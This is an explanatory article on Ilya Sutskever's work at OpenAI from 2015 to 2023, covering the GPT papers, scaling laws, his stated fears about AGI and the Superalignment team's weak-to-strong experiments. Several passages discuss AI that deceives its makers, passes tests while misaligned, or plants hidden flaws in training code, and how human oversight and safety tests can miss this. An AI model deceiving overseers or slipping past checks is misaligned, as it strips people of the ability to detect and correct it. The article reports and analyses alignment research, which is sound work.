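# Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, 2015–2023

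## What did Sutskever contribute to the research that led to GPT?

Ilya Sutskever is a computer scientist who co-founded OpenAI in December 2015 and led its research until late 2023. OpenAI developed ChatGPT and the GPT (generative pre-trained transformer) language models. In November 2023, as a board member, he voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and within days he signed a letter asking for Altman's return.

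Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work; the standard in OpenAI's charter is outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Scaling, the approach most associated with Sutskever, means improving a model by training a larger network on more data with more computing power. It is less clear how much of the GPT work was his own.

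### From Toronto to OpenAI

Sutskever's family emigrated from Russia to Israel and then to Canada, where he studied at the University of Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set during training. *What Does OpenAI Really Want?*, a Wired feature by Steven Levy (2023), reports that Sutskever, as a student, proposed writing his own programming language for a tedious project. Hinton warned him against a distraction that looked likely to take a month, and Sutskever replied that he had already done it that morning.

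In 2012 Sutskever, Alex Krizhevsky and Hinton presented AlexNet, a network that learned to recognise objects from a very large collection of labelled photographs and easily beat the competition. It used little computing power by later standards, running on two graphics processors, as Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Ilya Sutskever*. He then moved to Google, where he co-invented sequence-to-sequence learning, in which a network reads one string of words and writes another, such as a translation. Both used a fairly general network and plenty of data, with few rules written by hand.

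Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, sent Sutskever an unsolicited email in mid-2015 inviting him to a dinner with Elon Musk and Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. They discussed whether anyone could still catch up with Google and its subsidiary DeepMind. According to Levy, Sutskever then wrote a message saying he was willing to lead the project, but it stayed in his drafts folder. Altman asked again, and Sutskever signed on after months of counteroffers from Google.

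The founders made OpenAI a nonprofit because they thought a lab without a profit motive would be less tempted to put products ahead of safety. At the launch, Musk and Altman promised to share its work with the world, but within weeks Sutskever's emails were less enthusiastic about that promise. In 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit arm, controlled by the nonprofit's board, to raise money for computing power. This let investors put in billions while the board kept the power to dismiss the chief executive.

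OpenAI's launch announcement named Sutskever research director. He was chief scientist by the time he was interviewed on the Lex Fridman Podcast, just before the pandemic. In OpenAI's early years, researchers tried video games and robotics, but Brockman later admitted to Levy that "nothing was working."

### Predicting the next token

The approach that worked was to train a GPT model on a simple task, guessing how a text continues. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. The network reads a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which had 50,257 entries in GPT-2. The training program then calculates a penalty called the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. It shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have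 reduced the penalty, and repeats the process with more text. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is always the next token.

Take the words "The cat sat on the", and suppose the network gives "mat" a probability of 0.2. If "mat" does come next, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. Once training has raised the probability to 0.5, the loss is 0.69. Complete confidence in the right token would cost nothing, and a probability of 0.01 would cost 4.61. For a passage of T tokens the loss is the average:

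L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t, given the tokens before it)

Four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1 give an average loss of 1.15. Researchers often raise *e* to this number and call the result perplexity. Here it is about 3.2, so the network's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely tokens.

The loss also measures how well the network can compress text. A compression program that uses the network's probabilities can store a token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the network gave that token, so text that the network predicts well takes few bits to store.

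### Why prediction might require understanding

Sutskever disagreed with the many researchers in the 2010s who thought next-word prediction was too shallow to lead far. He argued that to predict text well enough, a network has to model whatever produced it. His best-known illustration, from a public conversation with Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang in March 2023, is a detective novel. After hundreds of pages of characters, clues and false trails, the detective gathers everyone in a room and is about to name the criminal. To predict the next word well, a reader has to have solved the crime.

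He gave a more formal version in August 2023 at the Simons Institute, a centre for theoretical computer science in Berkeley. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*, he could not talk about much of OpenAI's current research and so went back to an idea from 2016. Call a large mass of unlabelled text X, and the data for some task of interest Y. Let K stand for the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given set of data. A standard result, true up to a small correction, is that

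K(X, Y) ≈ K(X) + K(Y given X)

The shortest program for both sets together is thus about as long as the shortest program for X plus what is needed to produce Y given X. If X contains any pattern that helps with Y, the best joint compressor uses it. A learner that compresses both sets as well as possible therefore gets as much help with the task as the unlabelled text can give, and next-token prediction is a practical way to compress.

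No program can compute K in general, and the theorem does not show how close a network of realistic size will come to the ideal compressor. In the GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues, including Sutskever, argued that a perfect solution to text prediction would also solve the tasks that people demonstrate in text. They left open whether training could reach that solution in practice. In the detective example, the culprit's name is one token among perhaps a hundred thousand, so a network can reach a very low average loss and still get the name wrong. It can also get the name right without following the clues, by picking the least likely suspect because novels often do. A low loss is therefore weak evidence of understanding until someone tests the network on problems it has not seen.

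### Four papers, 2017 to 2020

Sutskever co-wrote four papers in which OpenAI ran that test at increasing scale. He is listed last on the first three, a position that often goes to a senior adviser in machine learning, and second to last on the fourth.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Number of authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment model (2017) | about 82 million | 82 million Amazon reviews | 3 |
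| GPT-1 (2018) | 117 million | over 7,000 unpublished books | 4 |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | 40 GB from web pages linked on Reddit | 6 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages | 31 |

The series starts with Alec Radford, who joined OpenAI in 2016 and wanted to find any use at all for language models. His first attempt, on two billion Reddit comments, failed. He was short of computing power, so he turned to a narrower body of text, Amazon reviews. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network to predict the reviews one byte at a time. A recurrent network reads text in order and keeps a running summary, in this case a list of 4,096 numbers. Training took a month on four graphics processors. The trained network needed 1.12 bits for each eight-bit byte, so it could compress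 reviews to about a seventh of their size, not counting the network itself.

They then trained a simple classifier on the 4,096 numbers to judge whether sentences from film reviews were favourable. It was right 91.8% of the time on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard test, where the previous best was 90.2% from a combination of thirty models. The classifier relied almost entirely on one of the numbers. On a second set of film reviews, that number alone gave 92.3% accuracy, against 92.9% for the full list, and when the researchers fixed it at a positive or negative value, the network wrote reviews to match. The network had learned to represent sentiment without being given sentiment labels, which is a small, clear example of what Sutskever's argument predicts. But the ability did not generalise far. On Yelp reviews, which are about businesses rather than products, accuracy improved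 by little more than a percentage point as the number of labelled examples grew ten-thousandfold, and the network did poorly at judging whether two descriptions of pictures meant the same thing.

Levy reports that Sutskever and others pushed Radford to go beyond reviews. In 2017 eight Google researchers published the transformer, a network that processes the tokens of a passage in parallel and learns which are relevant to one another. Brockman remembers Sutskever's reaction as "That's what we've been waiting for." Radford tried the design and said he made more progress in two weeks than in the previous two years.

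*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, described the first result, GPT-1, in 2018. They trained a transformer to predict the text of unpublished novels, chosen partly because books have long connected passages. They then fine-tuned it by training it further on a modest set of labelled examples for each task, adding only a thin layer on top. GPT-1 beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tasks, most of which had systems built specially for them. It improved on the best earlier result for choosing the right ending to a short story by 8.9 percentage points. On one small data set about whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 56%, below the earlier best of 61.7%.

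For GPT-2, the researchers dropped fine-tuning. Web pages already contain translations, summaries, and questions with their answers, so a network trained to predict their text might also learn to do those tasks. Radford and colleagues collected pages from Reddit links with a net score of at least three. Without further training, the model set new records on 7 of 8 language-modelling data sets. Given a passage and questions about it, the model matched or beat three of four systems that had learned from over 127,000 examples. Performance also rose steadily across the four sizes they trained. With a filter for unsuitable words, the smallest model correctly guessed the last word of a long passage 46% of the time, and the largest 63%. The largest still had not learned all it could from its training text, which was a reason to build a bigger one.

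*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a model similar in design to GPT-2 but more than a hundred times the size. The team studied "few-shot" use, in which a person types several worked examples into the prompt and the model continues the pattern with no change to its weights. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many, which beat models fine-tuned for the test. Larger models benefited more from examples. GPT-3 was still weak at some kinds of inference between sentences. A bug had also let some test questions into the training text, though the team judged the effect small on most tests.

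### Who did what

In Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), the host introduced Sutskever as the man whom Musk and others call the "foundational mind" behind GPT-3. The list of contributions at the end of the GPT-3 paper describes a smaller role. Brown and colleagues credit him as "an early advocate for scaling large generative likelihood models" who advised five of the researchers. They credit Dario Amodei, a research leader at OpenAI who later co-founded Anthropic, with designing and leading the research. They also credit Radford with first showing that language models can learn from examples in the prompt, and Tom Brown, Ben Mann and others with building the large models and running the experiments.

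The same list says that Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish first predicted that a giant language model would go on improving. The basis for that was Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a paper with ten authors, of whom Sutskever is not one. They trained transformers of many sizes, from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, and found that the loss follows a power law. With N parameters (leaving out those that merely encode the vocabulary and word positions), and enough data and training,

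L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

By this formula, a network of GPT-2's size would level off at a loss of about 2.3, and one of GPT-3's size at about 1.6. Similar laws hold for the amount of data (exponent 0.095) and for computing power when it is used optimally (exponent 0.050). The network's shape has little effect by comparison.

The exponents are small, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by only 0.95, and halving the loss takes about nine thousand times as many parameters. But the trend was smooth, so OpenAI could estimate what a very expensive model would achieve before paying for it. The law also implied that as computing budgets grow, most of the increase should go into larger networks and much less into more text. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the building of models as large as GPT-3 to that recommendation. GPT-3's loss was very close to the curve.

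Sutskever believed in scaling before other people found the law that justified it. His contribution was real, but closer to a research director's than an inventor's. He backed Radford when language models looked like toys, saw early what the transformer was good for, and argued for larger models. The GPT-2 paper lists him and Amodei as equal contributors. Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora and an OpenAI board member, told Levy that exploiting the transformer meant running the lab more like an engineering organisation, with researchers giving up their own elegant projects for "more tedious, less elegant work." It helped to have a chief scientist who would argue for that change.

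It is harder to say how much Sutskever's contribution mattered. Brockman, his friend and co-founder, gave his account of Sutskever and the transformer in 2023, after ChatGPT had made the choice of transformers look wise. The GPT-3 paper's list of contributions deserves more weight on GPT-3, because it dates from 2020 and Sutskever put his name to the paper. The earlier papers have no such list, and his influence on them may have been greater.

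### "Back to the age of research"

Five years later the early advocate of scaling had become doubtful about it. In November 2025, by then head of his own company, Safe Superintelligence, he told Patel that the years from 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take. Now, he thought, it was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers." (By this calendar, nearly all of his own work on GPT belongs to the first age.)

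His two main reasons were that the supply of text is finite, so pre-training cannot keep scaling up indefinitely, and that models "generalize dramatically worse than people." He compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for ten thousand hours and wins contests, but has a less impressive career than a classmate who practised for a hundred and had a feel for the subject. He did not believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything, and he estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

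The second reason counts against his old argument. If prediction at scale had led networks to model the world as thoroughly as the detective example suggests, they should cope better with unfamiliar problems than he now says they do. The scaling law is compatible with his doubt, since with Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for computing power, a hundredfold increase lowers the loss by only about a fifth. But the loss doesn't directly measure ability, which improved considerably from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He also has an interest in the answer, because Safe Superintelligence has less money than its largest rivals and is betting on a different technical approach.

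He told Patel that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out." According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements without a stall, but that something important will still be missing. Progress in 2026 fits the clarification better than the original remark, since models have kept improving fast, notably in mathematics and programming. It is still unclear whether something is missing, because the improvement could have come from larger training runs, new ideas of the kind he was asking for, or both.

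## What did Sutskever mean by "Feel the AGI", and what did he fear?

Sutskever's doubts about scaling came late. In 2022 and 2023 he expected AGI soon, and he often told colleagues at OpenAI to "feel the AGI", meaning that they should take that prospect seriously. The best-known stories about him from those years involve a chant, a burned effigy and a bunker. They come mostly from Karen Hao, a journalist who first reported from inside OpenAI in 2019 and later wrote *Empire of AI* (2025), and most of her sources on him are anonymous. His fears are better documented, because he had been writing them down since 2016.

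### The chant and the effigy

Hao and Charlie Warzel published the first two stories in The Atlantic in November 2023, a few days after Altman's dismissal. They wrote that Sutskever had begun to behave like a spiritual leader, and that he led employees in chanting "Feel the AGI!" at OpenAI's 2022 holiday party, held at the California Academy of Sciences in San Francisco. He seems to have also asked "do you feel the AGI" in job interviews, according to *Altman@Microsoft, Shear@OpenAI, Chaos@Everywhere*, a news video from the same week that apparently relied on the word of a researcher who ended up at Google DeepMind. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute says people at OpenAI often used the phrase tongue in cheek, but that it had "a serious aspect". Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, meant it seriously when he resigned in 2024 and ended a critical farewell post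 by urging his colleagues to feel the AGI.

Accounts differ on when Sutskever burned the effigy. Business Insider's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever once burned a wooden effigy* (2023) relays the Atlantic version, in which two people familiar with the event said that he commissioned a wooden figure from a local artist to represent an "unaligned" AI, and burned it at a leadership offsite "earlier this year", meaning 2023. Hao's book puts the burning in September 2022, at Tenaya Lodge, a hotel near Yosemite. She worked on both accounts, and the later one gives a month and a place, so September 2022 is probably right. If so, he burned the figure two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and can't have been reacting to its commercial success.

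The book also reports that Sutskever told the executives the figure stood for an AGI that OpenAI had built and believed to be aligned, but had then caught lying. He said the company's duty was to destroy it. This duty demands more than a general promise to be careful. A deceitful system would behave well in tests, so OpenAI would have every reason to think it had succeeded, and would then have to give up the most valuable thing it had ever made.

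### What he wrote and said himself

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Sutskever emailed Musk about *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. The email was later published by Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that publishes documents from court cases. The essay discussed a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves so quickly that it surpasses human ability before anyone can respond. Sutskever reasoned that if this happened, and a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would let any "unscrupulous" person with enough computing power build the unsafe kind. OpenAI should therefore share less as it came closer to AGI. He took the "open" in OpenAI to mean that everyone should benefit from AI, and wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still right for the time being because it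 helped with recruiting.

Musk answered "Yup", as OpenAI pointed out when he later accused the company of abandoning its mission. Sutskever's argument also depends on an unstated premise, that OpenAI would be more careful than whoever might copy its work.

By September 2017 he was less willing to assume that. The founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, and Musk wanted majority ownership and full control, according to an account OpenAI published while Musk was suing it. On 20 September, five days after Musk had created the new company on paper, Sutskever wrote to him and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He opened by calling the talks "the highest stakes conversation" he and Brockman had ever taken part in (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). He warned Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (quoted in Futurism,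 *The goal of OpenAI is to make the future good*).

His reasoning was short. Musk worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and Sutskever and Brockman worried about it too. It therefore made no sense to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose, when they could design one that ruled this out. The argument works even if Musk had the best intentions, because it concerns what the structure would allow. (In the same email they told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement either.)

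Sutskever talked publicly about these worries in a short Guardian film, *Ilya: the AI scientist shaping the world*. *Can Humanity Survive AI* notes that the interviews date from 2016 to 2019, so they don't show his state of mind when the film came out on 2 November 2023, about two weeks before the dismissal. In them he says that AI will solve unemployment, disease and poverty, but that it will also make fake news and cyberattacks far worse and could create "infinitely stable dictatorships".

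In the film, he worries mainly about AGIs as autonomous beings with their own goals. Humans are fond of animals, he says, but don't ask their permission before building a highway between two cities. He expected AGIs acting on their own behalf to treat people the same way by default. If developers failed to give the first ones the right goals, he thought, natural selection would favour systems that put their own survival first. Teams racing each other would have less time to prevent this, so he wanted several countries to build AGI together.

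The strength of the highway comparison is that it doesn't require the AI to hate humans. The argument from selection is weaker because developers do much of the selecting, and they have commercial reasons to keep systems that do what customers ask. Selection could therefore push in either direction until the systems are beyond anyone's control.

On 9 February 2022, according to Futurism, Sutskever tweeted that "it may be that today's large neural networks are slightly conscious." Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, replied "Nope" and said that consciousness would need a kind of architecture that no current network had. The computer scientist Judea Pearl wanted to see "deep understanding" of some domain first, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is AI conscious already?*. Al-Sibai's *Researchers Furious Over Claim That AI Is Already Conscious* quotes ruder replies. Jürgen Geuter, a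 German technology critic, suspected a sales pitch, and Leon Derczynski, a computer scientist in Copenhagen, said that a teapot orbiting the Sun was more plausible, since "we have good definitions of teapots". Sutskever posted that "Ego is (mostly) the enemy."

A few people defended the post, including Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher at MIT. Altman defended it up to a point, but he didn't expect GPT-3 or even GPT-4 to be conscious "in any way we use the word". *Neural nets are not "slightly conscious"* (Last Week in AI, 2022) described Sutskever's tweets as scattered thoughts rather than serious proclamations, and said this one could be reasonable only with a particular definition of consciousness. Derczynski's joke makes much the same point, which is the best of the objections because nobody can check the claim without a definition. Sutskever's fears don't depend on the claim, since an AI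 with no experiences could still build the highway in his analogy.

In July 2023 he listed his concerns in a more orderly way in an interview with Sven Strohband. According to the transcript in *Ilya Sutskever's thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)*, he was thinking about a decade ahead, and was worried mainly about superintelligence rather than the chatbots of the day. He said an AGI would be something like a co-worker, while a superintelligence would be far more capable. His first concern was alignment, which he compared to making a nuclear reactor that won't melt down even if there is an earthquake or someone drives a truck into it. The second was that the people controlling the superintelligence would have interests of their own, a problem he hoped the superintelligence would help solve. The third was that even if all that went well, ideas and organisations would keep changing through natural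 selection, and he wondered whether people might respond by becoming part AI.

The hope about human interests is the least convincing part, because it depends on alignment having already succeeded and on the people in charge letting a superintelligence persuade them not to use their power.

That October he told MIT Technology Review that superintelligence might arrive within ten years, as Mollman (2023) reports in *Who is Ilya Sutskever*. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI Cofounder* quotes him as saying in the same interview that the impact of AI would be "monumental, earth-shattering". In a TED talk that month, *The exciting, perilous journey toward AGI*, he argued that unprecedented collaboration would make AGI safe. In another interview a few weeks later, excerpted in the news video, he explained part of his optimism by saying that more people will want a "humanity loving superintelligence"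 as they experience better AI.

### The bunker

In private he had sounded less confident that summer. The account comes from an extract of Hao's book that The Atlantic ran in May 2025 and that Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes. While laying out a plan to a group of new researchers, Sutskever began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker". One of them interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," he said, and added that going into it would be optional.

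One researcher who was present told Hao about this exchange. Two other sources confirmed that Sutskever commonly mentioned such a bunker, but that doesn't mean they heard this conversation. Some retellings miss this distinction, including Al-Sibai's *OpenAI's Top Scientist Wanted to "Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI"*, which places two more people in the room. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) asked OpenAI and Sutskever for comment for *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, but neither replied.

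The word "rapture" came from the researcher, not from Sutskever. The researcher told Hao that some people, "Ilya being one of them", believe that building AGI "will bring about a rapture". VICE turned this into a headline that Sutskever wanted the bunker in case AGI caused the rapture. In Hao's account, he wanted it because governments everywhere would badly want the technology, and the scientists who built it would need protection. That makes more sense, because a bunker would be little use against a superintelligence but might help against a state that wanted to seize the people who knew how to make one. He may still have been partly joking, and his remark about the bunker being optional sounds like it.

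Hao also reports that by then Sutskever was spending half his time on safety, after years of spending most of it making models more capable. Geoffrey Hinton and another person told her that he now thought AGI was imminent. People around him found him more excited and more afraid than ever, and he was also losing faith in Altman.

### Fears that conflict

"AGI risk" covers several different worries in all this, and he had a different remedy for each.

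| Fear | Where it appears | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A system with the wrong goals, or one that deceives its makers | The film, the effigy, the July 2023 interview | Alignment research; destroying a deceitful model |
| An unscrupulous outsider building AGI | The 2016 email | Publishing less |
| One person or company controlling AGI | The 2017 email, the July 2023 interview | A structure that gives nobody sole control |
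| States racing or fighting for AGI | The film, the bunker | Several countries building it together; protecting the scientists |

Sutskever expressed the 2016 and 2017 fears in his own emails. The evidence that he specifically feared a lying AI depends on Hao's account of the effigy, and the evidence that he feared governments would come after OpenAI's scientists depends on her account of the bunker.

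The remedies also conflict. A lab that stops publishing keeps its methods from reckless outsiders, but it also concentrates control of them, so it matters much more who runs the lab. OpenAI's answer was a nonprofit board that could dismiss the chief executive, so much depended on whether that power would work in practice.

Sutskever raised a similar conflict in a Twitter poll, reported by Futurism, that asked whether people should make a superintelligence that is "deeply obedient" to its creators or one that truly loves humanity. An obedient one would give whoever commanded it the absolute control that he had warned Musk about. One that loved humanity but didn't obey would be a disaster if the love turned out to be fake, and nobody could then switch it off. By November 2023, when he spoke of a "humanity loving superintelligence", he seems to have preferred love, though the burned effigy stood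 for the risk that such love would be fake.

### Religion, morale or warning?

Hao thinks the rituals are part of something like a religion. In *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book, she describes two camps in Silicon Valley: the Doomers, who fear that AGI will wipe out humanity, and the Boomers, who want it as fast as possible. She argues that they were "preaching from the same bible", since both treated AGI as close to certain and claimed the moral authority to keep it under their own control. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the "Quasi-Religious" Push*, she says she uses the term "quasi-religious" because there is no scientific evidence that anyone can build AGI, so confidence in it is pure belief. She says that when she asks people in either camp exactly how AGI would lead to utopia or ruin, they can't tell her.

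This is a fair description of the atmosphere. A colleague of Sutskever's used religious language independently of Hao, and the 2016 email clearly shows an insider deciding that insiders should keep the science to themselves. The claim that there was "no scientific evidence" is weaker, and AI's progress since Hao's interview has made it harder to defend. Sutskever had seen models improve predictably with scale for years, which was a reason to expect much more capable ones, though not to expect AGI by any particular date. He also gave arguments, though with gaps, for how things might go wrong, using the examples of the highway and the race between teams.

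A second possibility is that Sutskever used the slogan to motivate staff. The evidence is mainly that he used it at a party and in job interviews, and that Roetzer reports people using it half in jest. Hao says that scientists looked down on the term AGI when OpenAI adopted it, so the company drew on a small group of believers. A shared phrase would have helped to find and keep them. Altman had written in 2013 that the best way to build a religion is to build a company. But that is evidence about Altman, and Hao told Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* that it is hard to know whether even he believes or finds the belief useful. None of these accounts describes Sutskever planning the chant for effect.

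Sutskever's colleagues disagreed about whether he was sincere. According to one news video, an OpenAI research scientist wrote during the fight over Altman's dismissal that Sutskever "does not care about safety or humanity" and was driven by ego. The video also cites another employee, who saw in him a "near sacred mandate to avoid doom at any cost". His emails from 2016 and 2017 are better evidence than either remark, because he wrote them privately, years earlier, when he was not trying to rouse staff or justify a dismissal. They make it likely that he meant his warnings.

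The chant may well have been mostly for morale, but with the effigy he was telling OpenAI's executives that they might one day have to destroy their best work.

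## What did the Superalignment team set out to do, and what did it achieve?

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to work on the danger that worried Sutskever most, a superintelligence that does not do what people intend. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the most capable humans in nearly every field. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which Sutskever wrote with Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems. They would lead the team together, and Sutskever made it his main research focus. OpenAI also promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, for use over the four years.

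OpenAI admitted that it had no way of controlling a superintelligence, which it thought could arrive within the decade. To meet OpenAI's demanding standard for success, the team would have to convince other researchers in machine learning and AI safety that it had solved the problem. Other teams remained responsible for the safety of ChatGPT and other current products.

### Why human feedback would stop working

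At the time, companies aligned chatbots mainly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several answers to the same request and pick the best. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Further training adjusts the chatbot's weights to make it more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

All of this depends on people being able to tell which answer is better. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the team's main paper, gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Nobody could reliably say whether the code followed the instructions or was safe to run, so people would reward code that looked right. If reviewers always overlook a certain kind of security hole, the reward model will learn to score code with the hole as highly as code without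 it, and more highly if the hole makes the program shorter. Collecting more feedback from the same reviewers wouldn't help, because they would overlook the hole again.

OpenAI planned to have AI do most of the alignment research. The company wanted to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align increasingly capable systems. People would still have to align the first such researcher, and the plan named several kinds of research for that.

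Scalable oversight uses AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems, for example by pointing out mistakes. Leike had reported an early result in a December 2022 blog post, *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. People found 50% more flaws with a model's critiques than they did alone, though the task was not hard for humans. Research on generalization concerns how a model trained on tasks that people can supervise behaves on tasks that nobody can supervise. To check the resulting system, the team planned automated searches for bad behaviour and automated interpretability, which looks for problems inside the network rather than in its answers.

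The last item was adversarial testing, in which researchers deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their methods detect the misalignment. It was a laboratory version of the story Sutskever had told when he burned the effigy, about an AGI that only seemed aligned. The testing is limited because researchers can only plant faults they have thought of.

### Training a strong model with a weak one

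Because nobody had a superhuman model to experiment on, Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system. Sutskever and Leike are the only two of the paper's twelve authors not marked as primary authors.

For each task, the team fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They then fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those labels. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels to estimate the best the large model could do. The student might copy the supervisor's mistakes, or it might do better than the supervisor, which is called weak-to-strong generalization. The student could do better because a large model has already learned a great deal from predicting text, so the labels may only need to indicate which task people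 want done.

The team measured it as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the small model is right 60% of the time, the student 80% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is (80 − 60) / (90 − 60), or about 0.67. A student no better than the small model scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling model scores 1.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. There were three kinds of task. The first was 22 standard language tests with yes-or-no answers, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model had to find the best move. The third was reward modelling on ChatGPT data, in which the model had to predict which of two answers a person preferred.

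| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language tests | Over 20% even across very large gaps; often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss: from about 25% to nearly 80% across the largest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; up to 40% or more across small gaps | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers: 10 to 20 points more |

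Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every case. The confidence loss is an extra term in training that rewards the student for being confident in its own prediction, even when the label disagrees. If the label is "false" but the student strongly predicts "true", the extra term counteracts the push towards "false" from ordinary training. When a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 using this method, GPT-4 performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on the language tests. The term helps only if the student's own prediction tends to be right, and it made results slightly worse when the student was not much larger than its supervisor.

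The other results were less encouraging. On chess, a larger student recovered less of the gap for a given supervisor, which is a problem if the aim is to supervise far more capable models. Results were worst on reward modelling, which matters most because it is the step in RLHF that was expected to fail. The team could raise the PGR to 30–40%, but only by using the correct answers to decide when to stop training, and nobody will have those answers for a superhuman model. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly, and called their methods proofs of concept.

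### Where the analogy fails

Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their small models differ from people. Future systems will probably be very good at predicting what humans think, because they learn from human writing, so a system trained on human labels may simply reproduce human judgement, including its mistakes. The student models in the experiment had no such practice at imitating small models. Probably the most important result in the paper is in an appendix. When Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial by adding the small model's opinion to every question, the gains almost vanished. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

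The kind of errors supervisors make also matters. In a simplified experiment, students did far better than supervisors whose errors were random, because random errors cancel out over many examples, but only slightly better than supervisors whose errors followed an easily learned pattern. Human errors often follow such patterns.

The large models' training text also probably included examples of people performing many of the tasks, whereas no text will contain examples of superhuman work. To test whether this mattered, the team used AlexNet, the network that Sutskever had helped to build in 2012, to label pictures for newer networks previously trained only on unlabelled pictures. The newer networks still recovered about half the gap. This result is reassuring, but it comes from one experiment, and sorting photographs is very different from judging whether a plan is safe.

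The paper also lists assumptions behind the wider plan, including that models are not already deceptive after pre-training, and that AI will improve gradually enough for moderately superhuman systems to finish the alignment research in time. Burns and colleagues did not think these assumptions were necessarily true.

### Using AI to align AI

The plan seems circular. People can rely on an automated researcher's work only if they know the researcher is aligned, but they want the researcher because they don't know how to align such systems.

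Leike had replied to this in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. He argued that the first automated researcher would not need to be fully aligned, because people would check its work and discard whatever they could not verify. Checking work is usually easier than producing it, he argued, just as it is easier to see who is winning a football match than to play well, or to compare phones than to build one. While co-leading the team, he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that this also applied to alignment research.

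Leike's evidence that research is easier to check than to produce came from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. A paper there takes perhaps a thousand hours to write and about twelve to review. Two committees judging the same papers still agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept them. That rate is weaker evidence than it sounds, because NeurIPS accepts only about a quarter of submissions, so two committees choosing at random would agree more than 60% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the accepted papers are correct. Leike noted that checking is much harder when the author is trying to deceive, and that a malicious system could plant a flaw in training code by controlling only its random numbers.

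In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute make the objection without assuming any deceit. They are concerned with "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear standard of success and which people systematically misjudge. One example is deciding how much a laboratory honesty test reveals about a model's behaviour in the world. If people train AI systems to do research by approving or rejecting their work, the remaining errors will mostly be ones that people fail to notice.

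They also point out that individually correct results can mislead when combined. Suppose a lab runs five safety tests, each with a 10% chance of passing a dangerous model. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five pass it is 1 in 100,000. If they share a blind spot, the chance could be close to 10%. Copies of one AI system are likely to share blind spots. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but in AI safety they might be exposed only after a company has released a misaligned system.

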